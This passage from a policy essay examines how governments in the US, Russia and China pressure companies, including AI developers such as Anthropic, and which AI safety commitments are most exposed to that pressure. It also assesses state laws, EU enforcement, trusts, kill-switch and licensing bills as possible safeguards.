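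Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead. All four won in 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, where Judge Richard Leon struck down the order against WilmerHale "in its entirety as unconstitutional". In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge John Bates wrote that the orders targeted firms that "did not bow to the current presidential administration's political orthodoxy". George W. Bush, a Republican, appointed both judges.

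The Justice Department told the appeals court on March 2, 2026 that it would abandon its appeals in the law firm cases, then reversed itself within 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. The department argues that the lower courts intruded on the president's constitutional powers. That argument is strongest for security clearances, which courts have traditionally left to the executive, and much weaker for clients' contracts. Three judges of the D.C. Circuit heard the case on May 14. The panel consisted of Neomi Rao, who later voted against Anthropic, and two judges appointed by Barack Obama (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Trump Official, Obama Picks to Decide Big Law Orders Case*, 2026). The firms' victories still stood in late July, when Law & Crime described their challenges as successful so far.

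Nine law firms may have settled a case that others won because they expected to lose clients before a judge could act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an order would cost a firm $300 million in lost clients before a ruling and another $700 million over the following years. Even if the firm is certain to win in court, it loses the first $300 million. Promising $100 million in free work would cost less, unless giving in also cost the firm more than $200 million in lost reputation. A legal system with excellent judges can therefore still have a low j for a business whose customers leave quickly. The firms may have overestimated the danger, however, since a judge blocked much of the order against Perkins Coie within a week, before Paul Weiss made its deal.

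The settlements were vague. At least some were unsigned, and they had no deadlines or enforcement mechanism, according to ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals?*. But the vague terms also let Trump raise his demands. The firms first agreed to help military veterans, and he later spoke of using them for trade deals and immigration cases, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

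Settling did not end the government's demands on the law firms. The American Bar Association had sued over the campaign and asked for records about Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the deals. On July 1, 2026, the Justice Department subpoenaed 14 law firms for their own communications with him, and it also wants their leaders to testify, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *DOJ Subpoenas 14 Law Firms Over Trump Executive Orders and Deals*. The four firms that had sued were subpoenaed too, so the subpoenas aren't evidence that settling made things worse. But settling does seem to have left firms less willing to resist. Masnick (2026), in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*, quotes a New York Times report that some of the firms with deals feared an executive order if they opposed the subpoenas. Yandex's concessions similarly gave it more time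 but did not end the state's demands.

### Intel, Nvidia and U.S. Steel

The government has also taken shares in companies. On August 7, 2025, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to Chinese companies. On August 22, Intel announced that the government would buy about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion. All of this money came from federal awards that Intel had already won but not yet received, so the government was asking for shares in return for payments it had previously offered without that condition.

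The U.S. government received no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. On paper, this gives it much less control than Chinese state bodies obtained with 1% of ByteDance's main unit. The closer American parallel is U.S. Steel. When a Japanese company bought it in June 2025, the government took a golden share with a veto over closing plants and moving the headquarters. That September, officials reportedly stopped U.S. Steel from idling a plant in Illinois by threatening to use this veto.

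In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from selling H20 chips in China, in return for export licenses. AMD, a rival chipmaker, made a similar agreement. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

The legal basis for these arrangements is doubtful. The CHIPS Act of 2022, which funded much of Intel's award, provides for financial assistance to chipmakers but doesn't mention taking shares in return. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law bars the government from charging fees for export license applications. In January 2026 the administration recast its 25% as a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad, which may be easier to defend. But the companies best placed to sue had agreed to the terms, so a court may never rule on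 whether the government had the power it used.

None of these companies is known to have dropped a published promise, so the deals provide little evidence about R, what a company loses by breaking one. They are evidence of how much officials can get from a company that needs a license or a grant. The Nvidia deal also concerned a security measure, since the United States restricts chip exports to keep advanced AI from the Chinese military. A restriction that officials will relax for a share of the revenue looks more like something to bargain with than a safety rule.

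### The case for applying the lessons

American officials now use several methods familiar from Russia and China. They have punished a company for refusing a demand, taken a golden share, and made licenses conditional on cooperation. Singh and Reuel list others that any state could use against an AI developer, including compulsory audits and a requirement to use government-run data centers. Each of these methods can have a legitimate purpose, as data protection did in the case of Didi, but they resemble Russian and Chinese practice because officials are free to choose the target.

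American companies have also behaved much like those in the Russian and Chinese cases. Eight law firms settled before receiving an order, and six AI suppliers accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms. If companies give way this early, good courts help them less than the indices imply. Some of the pressure is also lawful. In October 2026 a federal judge declined to block an order that requires government contractors to disavow certain diversity programs, according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*. AI developers that want federal contracts face the same kind of condition.

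In a June 2026 article for The Conversation, republished by the Miami Herald as *From oversight to coercion*, Clemson University philosopher Michael Gregory argues that authoritarian governments often control technology without censoring it directly. They discredit safeguards as ideological, as he thinks Trump's "woke AI" order did, which makes the safeguards politically risky to keep. In his account, "safety" then comes to mean that the state can control the system, and a company shows that it is safe by cooperating.

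Gregory compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. If every developer kept its restrictions, the government would have to buy a restricted model or none. But each developer fears that a rival will give way and win the contract, so each has a reason to give way first. Competition alone creates this problem in an ordinary race to the bottom, but Gregory argues that here the government maintains it by rewarding whoever gives in. He concludes that safety regulation can become a tool for coercing companies, so giving regulators more power doesn't necessarily protect citizens.

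The treatment of Anthropic is good evidence for part of Gregory's argument, because the supply chain designation turned a disagreement over two restrictions into a question about whether the company could be trusted. His wider claim is less convincing. He counts Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy as part of the pattern, but competition explains that change better. No American official is known to have punished a developer for testing its models for biological or cyber risks. And since Anthropic's restrictions were voluntary, keeping regulation weak would not have protected them. A regulator with clear rules and an appeal process might even give officials less discretion.

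### The case against

The main difference is that an American company can fight its government in court and survive, as Anthropic has so far, whereas Yandex ended up with owners the Kremlin had approved. American developers can also raise money from many investors who don't need an official's permission, although an official who controls chips or export licenses could still frighten some of those investors.

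Nobody has reported an exit ban on the founder of an American AI company, or agents coming to an executive's door with a 24-hour deadline. Trump did threaten Anthropic with criminal consequences, but no charges are known to have followed. The difference matters because threats against individuals worked fastest in Russia.

Power is also divided in the United States. California and New York have their own laws on frontier AI, which a president cannot repeal, though in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The press published Hegseth's ultimatum before it expired. This protection has weakened, since V-Dem's score for American freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. Still, reporters in Moscow or Beijing could hardly have covered a similar dispute so freely.

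Elections may be the most important difference. V-Dem rates election quality only in election years, so its 2025 score for the United States still relied on the 2024 vote. Nord and colleagues therefore called the 2026 midterms decisive. The opposition Democrats won them in November. A ruling party that can lose a national election has to consider how its opponents will use the powers it creates, which Russia's rulers have not had to consider for a long time.

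A democracy can also recover. Nord and colleagues count ten countries that were becoming more democratic in 2025 after a period of decline, including Poland and Brazil, where opposition candidates had won elections. But the damage can last. Two years after its change of government, Poland's score was still below its 2015 level.

### How representative are the known cases?

All these comparisons depend on cases that somebody noticed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials make 100 demands, and companies comply with 50 and refuse 50. If journalists learn of 40% of the compliant cases but only 10% of the refusals, they will report 20 cases of compliance and 5 refusals. Readers will conclude that companies comply 80% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

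The record can also understate how often companies give in. A company that hands over a user's data has good reason to keep quiet, as VKontakte did, while one that refuses may want publicity, as Durov and Anthropic did. The record probably exaggerates surrender when outsiders can see the result, such as a missing app, and understates it when nobody outside the company can see what happened.

The law firms show how pressure, and firms' responses to it, can go unseen. The Knight Institute reports that, besides the orders, a federal employment agency wrote to 20 firms in March 2025 asking about their diversity practices. The best-known figures cover only the nine firms that settled and the four that sued. They would not include a firm that refused a private approach and heard nothing more, or one that quietly turned away a client the president disliked. Masnick cites reporting by the legal journalist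 David Lat that large firms are mostly absent from lawsuits against the administration's policies. This suggests that some did turn clients away, though they may also have had commercial reasons to avoid such cases.

The companies also differ in what they had promised. A law firm's reputation rests partly on its willingness to oppose the government, so R should have been high for the firms that settled. That they settled anyway is discouraging for AI developers. But a corporate client can change law firms in days, while a business that has built its software around one AI model may need months to switch. Anthropic therefore had more time than the law firms to reach a judge before customers left.

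The Russian case also developed over a much longer period than the American one. Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, the FSB told VKontakte to close opposition groups in 2011, and Yandex's founders did not lose their company until 2024. Very little of this was visible at Russian internet companies in late 2001. American developers have been under strong pressure for less than two years, so their resistance so far doesn't show that they could resist for twenty. Nord and colleagues find that American democracy declined as much in about a year as Hungary's did in over four, but the speed of the early decline isn't enough to predict how far it will go. The United States also began with older courts and a stronger opposition than Russia ever had.

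The Russian and Chinese cases make it reasonable to expect vague threats, early concessions and further demands in the United States, but they can't show how often American companies' commitments will fail under pressure.

### Signs of movement in either direction

Some future events would help to show whether the United States is becoming more like Russia.

| Area | Towards the Russian path | Away from it |
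|---|---|---|
| Court rulings | Officials ignore a final ruling, or repeat the punishment under another law | Agencies deal normally with a company that has beaten them in court |
| Personal threats | Officials threaten executives with arrest, or foreign researchers with the loss of their visas, to change a company's policy | Pressure stays limited to contracts and money |
| Ownership | The state uses its shares to influence products, or helps an ally take over a company that refused a demand | The government sells its shares or stays passive |
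| Companies | Developers drop restrictions before anyone asks | More developers refuse a demand in public and keep their customers |
| Elections | The ruling party changes the rules so that it can't lose | Power changes hands, and the winners give up some of these tools |

The evidence so far is mixed. After the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs in early 2026, he imposed a new 10% tariff under a different law. This may be ordinary persistence, since governments often look for another legal route after losing a case, but if the administration did the same to a company, winning in court would protect that company much less. Nord and colleagues also report that the administration refused to follow some lower court orders. The midterm result, however, suggests that the Russian and Chinese cases apply less to the United States.

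A threat to jail an employee over a usage restriction would be the most alarming of these signs, but takeovers deserve attention too. VKontakte's owners removed Durov without any public order from the state, and a state-driven takeover of an American developer could also look like an ordinary business deal.

A change of president would test whether the problem comes from one administration or from the legal powers themselves. If the D.C. Circuit's reading of the supply chain law stands, a Democratic secretary of defense could use the law against a company whose terms the new government disliked.

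## Which safety commitments are most exposed to state pressure, and what could make them hold?

A safety commitment is most exposed to state pressure when an official would gain something if the company broke it and few people would find out. The following table applies both tests to seven common commitments. The ratings are judgments based on the cases in Russia, China and the United States.

| Commitment | What a government could gain by breaking it | How it could do so | Who would notice | Exposure |
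|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing certain government uses | The use itself, such as surveillance | Contract terms, or exclusion from government work | Everyone if the terms change, almost no one if officials ignore them on a classified network | High |
| Protecting model weights | A copy to retrain and run unsupervised | A secret order, or a purchase | A few security staff | High |
| Protecting staff who speak out | Silence about secret or embarrassing work | Loss of security clearances, or prosecution for leaks | The employee, who may not be free to talk | Fairly high |
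| Withholding a model above a danger threshold | Early or exclusive use of a strong model | A private request, or pressure to release it | The public after a release, few people if only the government gets a copy | Medium |
| Outside evaluation | Secrecy about a flaw it wants to exploit | Classifying the results, or choosing the evaluators | The evaluators | Medium |
| Reporting incidents | Secrecy about its own accidents | Classifying the incident | Staff, and perhaps the victims | Medium |
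| Pausing development | A lead over a rival country | Subsidies, contracts or emergency powers | Staff and competitors | Low for now |

The rating for weights is high because a government with its own copy of a model hardly needs the developer's permission for anything else. Its engineers can retrain the model and use it for purposes the developer's terms forbid. No developer has reported that a government forced it to hand over a model, but a government may not need to use force, since US agencies obtained Claude Gov under an ordinary agreement.

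A danger threshold is less exposed to state pressure because it mainly restricts a model's public release. As with DeepSeek's policy, the developer could give officials a private copy without breaking its promise, and officials may prefer that nobody else has one.

Governments often want outside evaluations. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Officials would be tempted to interfere mainly when a finding was useful or embarrassing. For example, if an evaluator discovered that a model could break into a common brand of router, the developer would want to warn the manufacturer, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it.

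Employees are often the only people who could reveal such interference. They already take risks when they criticize their employers. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, one of whom said they had lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). If the work is classified, a government can also threaten to prosecute employees who speak out.

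Competition will usually lead a company to break a promise to pause before any official pressures it to. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement Pacing the Frontier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides. The signatories evidently doubted that companies could slow down by themselves. The promise's low rating for exposure to state pressure could change quickly in a war, when a government might order a developer to keep going.

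### What California, New York and the European Union can enforce

California's SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. Its main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer can still legally weaken its framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

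*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind the law. Companies know most about their models, so the state lets them design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

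The penalties are small. Only California's attorney general can sue for them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that the framework duty covers. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. In the inequality R > q(1 − j)L, a $1 million fine adds almost nothing to R, and the bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt a company more.

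SB 53 also has two exceptions for the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Suppose a developer's framework requires two months of testing before anyone outside the company receives a new model, but a Pentagon contract requires delivery in two weeks. The developer could argue that the contract releases it from its duty to follow the framework. SB 53 can therefore hold companies to their safety commitments under commercial pressure, but much less reliably under federal pressure.

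SB 53's protection for employees has similar gaps. A developer may not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53 to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers. The protection covers only employees responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents, since legislators removed contractors before passage, and it does not apply to reports to the press. It would give little help to an engineer who learned that the military was lawfully doing something the company had promised to refuse.

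New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies much of SB 53, including the exclusion of lawful federal activity, according to a law firm's summary, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new state office can write further rules. Large, privately held developers must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. That would reveal a stake the size of the US government's 10% of Intel but not one the size of the Chinese state's 1% of ByteDance's main unit. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

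European penalties are much larger. Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers use it to show that they are meeting binding duties under the AI Act. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand access to a model, require safeguards, have a model withdrawn, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover. The office prefers to begin with technical discussions, so it may seldom use these powers. It also has a secure channel for whistleblowers and a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

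An American official who wanted a developer to stop testing its models could not cancel the developer's duties under the EU's AI Act. The developer would have to keep testing or give up its European customers. But the Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it does not support a ban like Anthropic's.

### Attempts to override state law

Federal politicians have tried several times to replace the state laws. In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that this version would immediately and permanently override state laws on catastrophic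 risk, while the private audits meant to replace them would take years to set up. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

By December the three main bills in Congress all left stronger state laws in place. Besides setting stricter rules, these laws can help a developer resist pressure from Washington. Officials in Sacramento and Albany don't work for the president, so the developer can point to a duty that Washington cannot waive by itself. If Congress left a single regulator, the president would need to influence only that regulator.

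### Trusts and foundations

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given people outside the business some control over it. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. According to the company, the trustees own no shares, choose their successors, and can elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation has appointed the directors of the business and been able to remove them, though it owned only about a quarter of the shares at the time of the restructuring.

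A trust that chooses directors can protect managers from shareholders. VKontakte's other owners could remove Pavel Durov when his refusals became inconvenient. Investors who wanted Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms would also have to persuade the directors chosen by its trust. This protection is limited because a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

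A state could also press the trustees, who usually have other careers. An official could threaten a trustee's employer without mentioning Anthropic. The people best qualified to be trustees often work closely with the government. Jason Matheny, one of the original trustees, ran RAND, a research organization that depends heavily on federal contracts, and stepped down as a trustee to avoid conflicts of interest. Another, Paul Christiano, left to join the US government's AI safety institute. Neither departure is evidence of pressure.

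OpenAI's foundation is a charity, which gives governments more direct ways to influence it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee the foundation, and they obtained safety promises before letting OpenAI restructure. They might help OpenAI keep those promises under federal pressure. But the IRS can challenge a charity's tax exemption, and a hostile administration could threaten to do so.

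A trust also does not reduce L, the loss that officials can inflict on the business. Anthropic had its trust in February 2026 and still stood to lose billions of dollars. A foundation can even serve the state, as Yandex's Public Interest Foundation did when it received a veto over decisions that affected national security.

### What a developer can make itself unable to do

Telegram's end-to-end encryption protected secret chats because the company could not read them. An AI developer can apply part of this idea by deleting conversations soon after they end, which leaves nothing for an official to demand later. It can also require several employees in different countries to approve any copying of the model's weights, so that threatening one employee isn't enough to obtain them.

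The comparison with encryption is imperfect because a messaging service only carries a message, while a model has to process the user's words to answer them. Special hardware can hide those words from the developer's staff, but it is somewhat less convenient and makes it harder for the developer to detect misuse. A government could also order the developer to start keeping records at any time.

Technical limits rarely work once a customer has the model and can retrain it. A developer could supply weights that stop working unless the developer renews a digital license every month, but the Pentagon would probably refuse them. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly because it feared, wrongly, that the company could similarly disable its models.

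*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. That ability would be useful if a model escaped human control. But the D.C. Circuit read the supply chain law to cover any supplier that can deny the use of its product, whatever the supplier's motive. Unless Congress reconciled the two laws, a developer might have to maintain a shutdown mechanism under one and risk exclusion under the other for having it.

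### Joint commitments and the antitrust suit

If every leading developer kept the same ban, the government could not easily avoid it by switching suppliers, so q, the chance of punishment, would be lower for each company. Pauses would also be easier to maintain if companies acted together, since none would lose customers to a rival that kept going.

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down together. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Similar public statements by executives are usually weak evidence of an agreement. A signed promise to pause together would be much easier to challenge in court, and its safety purpose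 might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' society defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public.

Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would protect firms less, because it would not stop private lawsuits like the subscribers'.

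A waiver that officials could withdraw would give them another way to press companies. The danger is greatest if companies jointly refuse to sell to the military on the military's terms, because prosecutors could call that a boycott. The Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law, answers to the president whose demand the companies would be refusing. Congress could reduce this risk by writing a narrow exemption into law. A July 2026 bill would let developers share information about security threats, with protections against anticompetitive behavior, according to the office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). It could help companies protect their weights, but a joint pause would need a broader law.

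### Publication and outside checks

A developer that published more about its dealings with governments would find it harder to give way to them in secret. It could report how many governments hold copies of its weights, which restrictions it has waived for them, and whether it has changed a model's refusals at an official's request. Officials can forbid some of these disclosures. To get around such bans, some internet companies have used a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret order, which they stop publishing if one arrives. Readers can then suspect that an order has come, but they can't learn what the government wanted.

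Outside evaluators can check claims that readers would otherwise have to take on trust. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Schiff argues for independent monitors inside every AI company. But a monitor checking military use would need a security clearance, which the government grants and can revoke.

Developers can also influence evaluators by paying them. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let developers pay their own evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who hopes for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient. Government evaluators avoid this conflict of interest, but their superiors can pressure them.

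Few people have the right expertise, and they also change jobs. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge, but they make it hard to find an evaluator with no ties to government or AI companies.

### Bills that would let a regulator block models

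Three major bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, so the state could enforce a pause on every developer instead of relying on their promises.

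Officials could use the same power to punish a company they dislike. Suppose two developers each have a model that is good at finding software flaws, and only one has accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause. A Commerce secretary could approve that developer's model in a week and spend four months studying the other's. The delay would look like caution whether or not it was meant as punishment.

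A blocking power raises L in the inequality and may lower j. Judge Lin struck down most of the orders against Anthropic partly because no statute authorized them. A badly drafted safety law could provide that authority and let officials lawfully threaten all of a company's sales.

A licensing system is more exposed to this abuse than a power to block, because an official can hurt a company by doing nothing. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If the safety standards are among them, the secretary could halt models for more than a year before the rules meant to guide that decision existed. The kill switch bill raises a similar concern. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill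 switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

### How to write the power more safely

Fixed criteria make it harder for a government to invent a reason for blocking a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the July text of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) use the same damage and casualty figures.

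Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's version might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The word "imminent" is the weakest part of the draft, because a model that could help someone build a weapon over the next year is dangerous on the day of its release, even if no attack is imminent. A better rule might allow a two-week stop on reasonable suspicion and require much stronger evidence for a longer one.

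The criteria should also apply to every developer. If an order against one model had to cover every model with the same measured ability, an official could not easily single out a company. Congress could forbid the regulator to consider a developer's public statements or its contract terms with other agencies.

Court review helps only if it is fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blocked release costs a developer $50 million a day and that a judge is certain to overturn the order. The developer loses $4.5 billion if the ruling takes 90 days and $500 million if it takes 10. A company that values its restriction at $1 billion would give it up rather than wait 90 days, but would keep it if the wait were 10. Some of the law firms that settled with Trump may have made a similar calculation. A good statute would therefore require written reasons and a hearing within days, before a judge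 who could see classified evidence. For licenses, it could set a deadline after which the developer may release the model unless the regulator objects, though an understaffed agency might then let a dangerous model through.

Independent appointments are harder to secure. All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary serves the president. Moving it to an independent agency would help less than it once would have, because presidents may now fire such agencies' members at will. Congress could instead bar the secretary from blocking a model for long unless a panel of outside scientists finds that the model meets the criteria. The president might still influence who joins the panel, so it would help to give members long, fixed terms and have several bodies appoint them.

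### Why binding rules may still be better

Officials who want to hurt a company can usually find an existing power to use against it. Hegseth, for example, did not need an AI safety law to punish Anthropic, because he could use procurement statutes. Rejecting safety regulation to deny officials power over models would therefore remove only one of their options.

Voluntary promises also fail even when no state is pressing companies to break them, as Anthropic's promise to pause did. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A rule that binds every developer removes much of the commercial reason to break it. It also helps managers who want to resist an official, because they can reply that skipping a test would be illegal.

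The SAFE AI Act's sponsors make the same argument in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), where they promise due process as well as oversight. They seem right about testing, incident reports and security, where a careful statute would probably do more good than its misuse would do harm. The case for licensing is weaker if the criteria are vague and the courts are slow.

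Regulating developers does little to protect their promises to refuse the government a particular use, so Congress would have to bind the military itself. In June 2026 Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the HALO Act, which would write safeguards on AI-assisted lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance into law, according to his office's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026). These limits would apply whichever company supplied the model, so the Pentagon could not escape them by changing suppliers. Someone would still have to check classified systems for violations. A later Congress could repeal the law, but only by a public vote.
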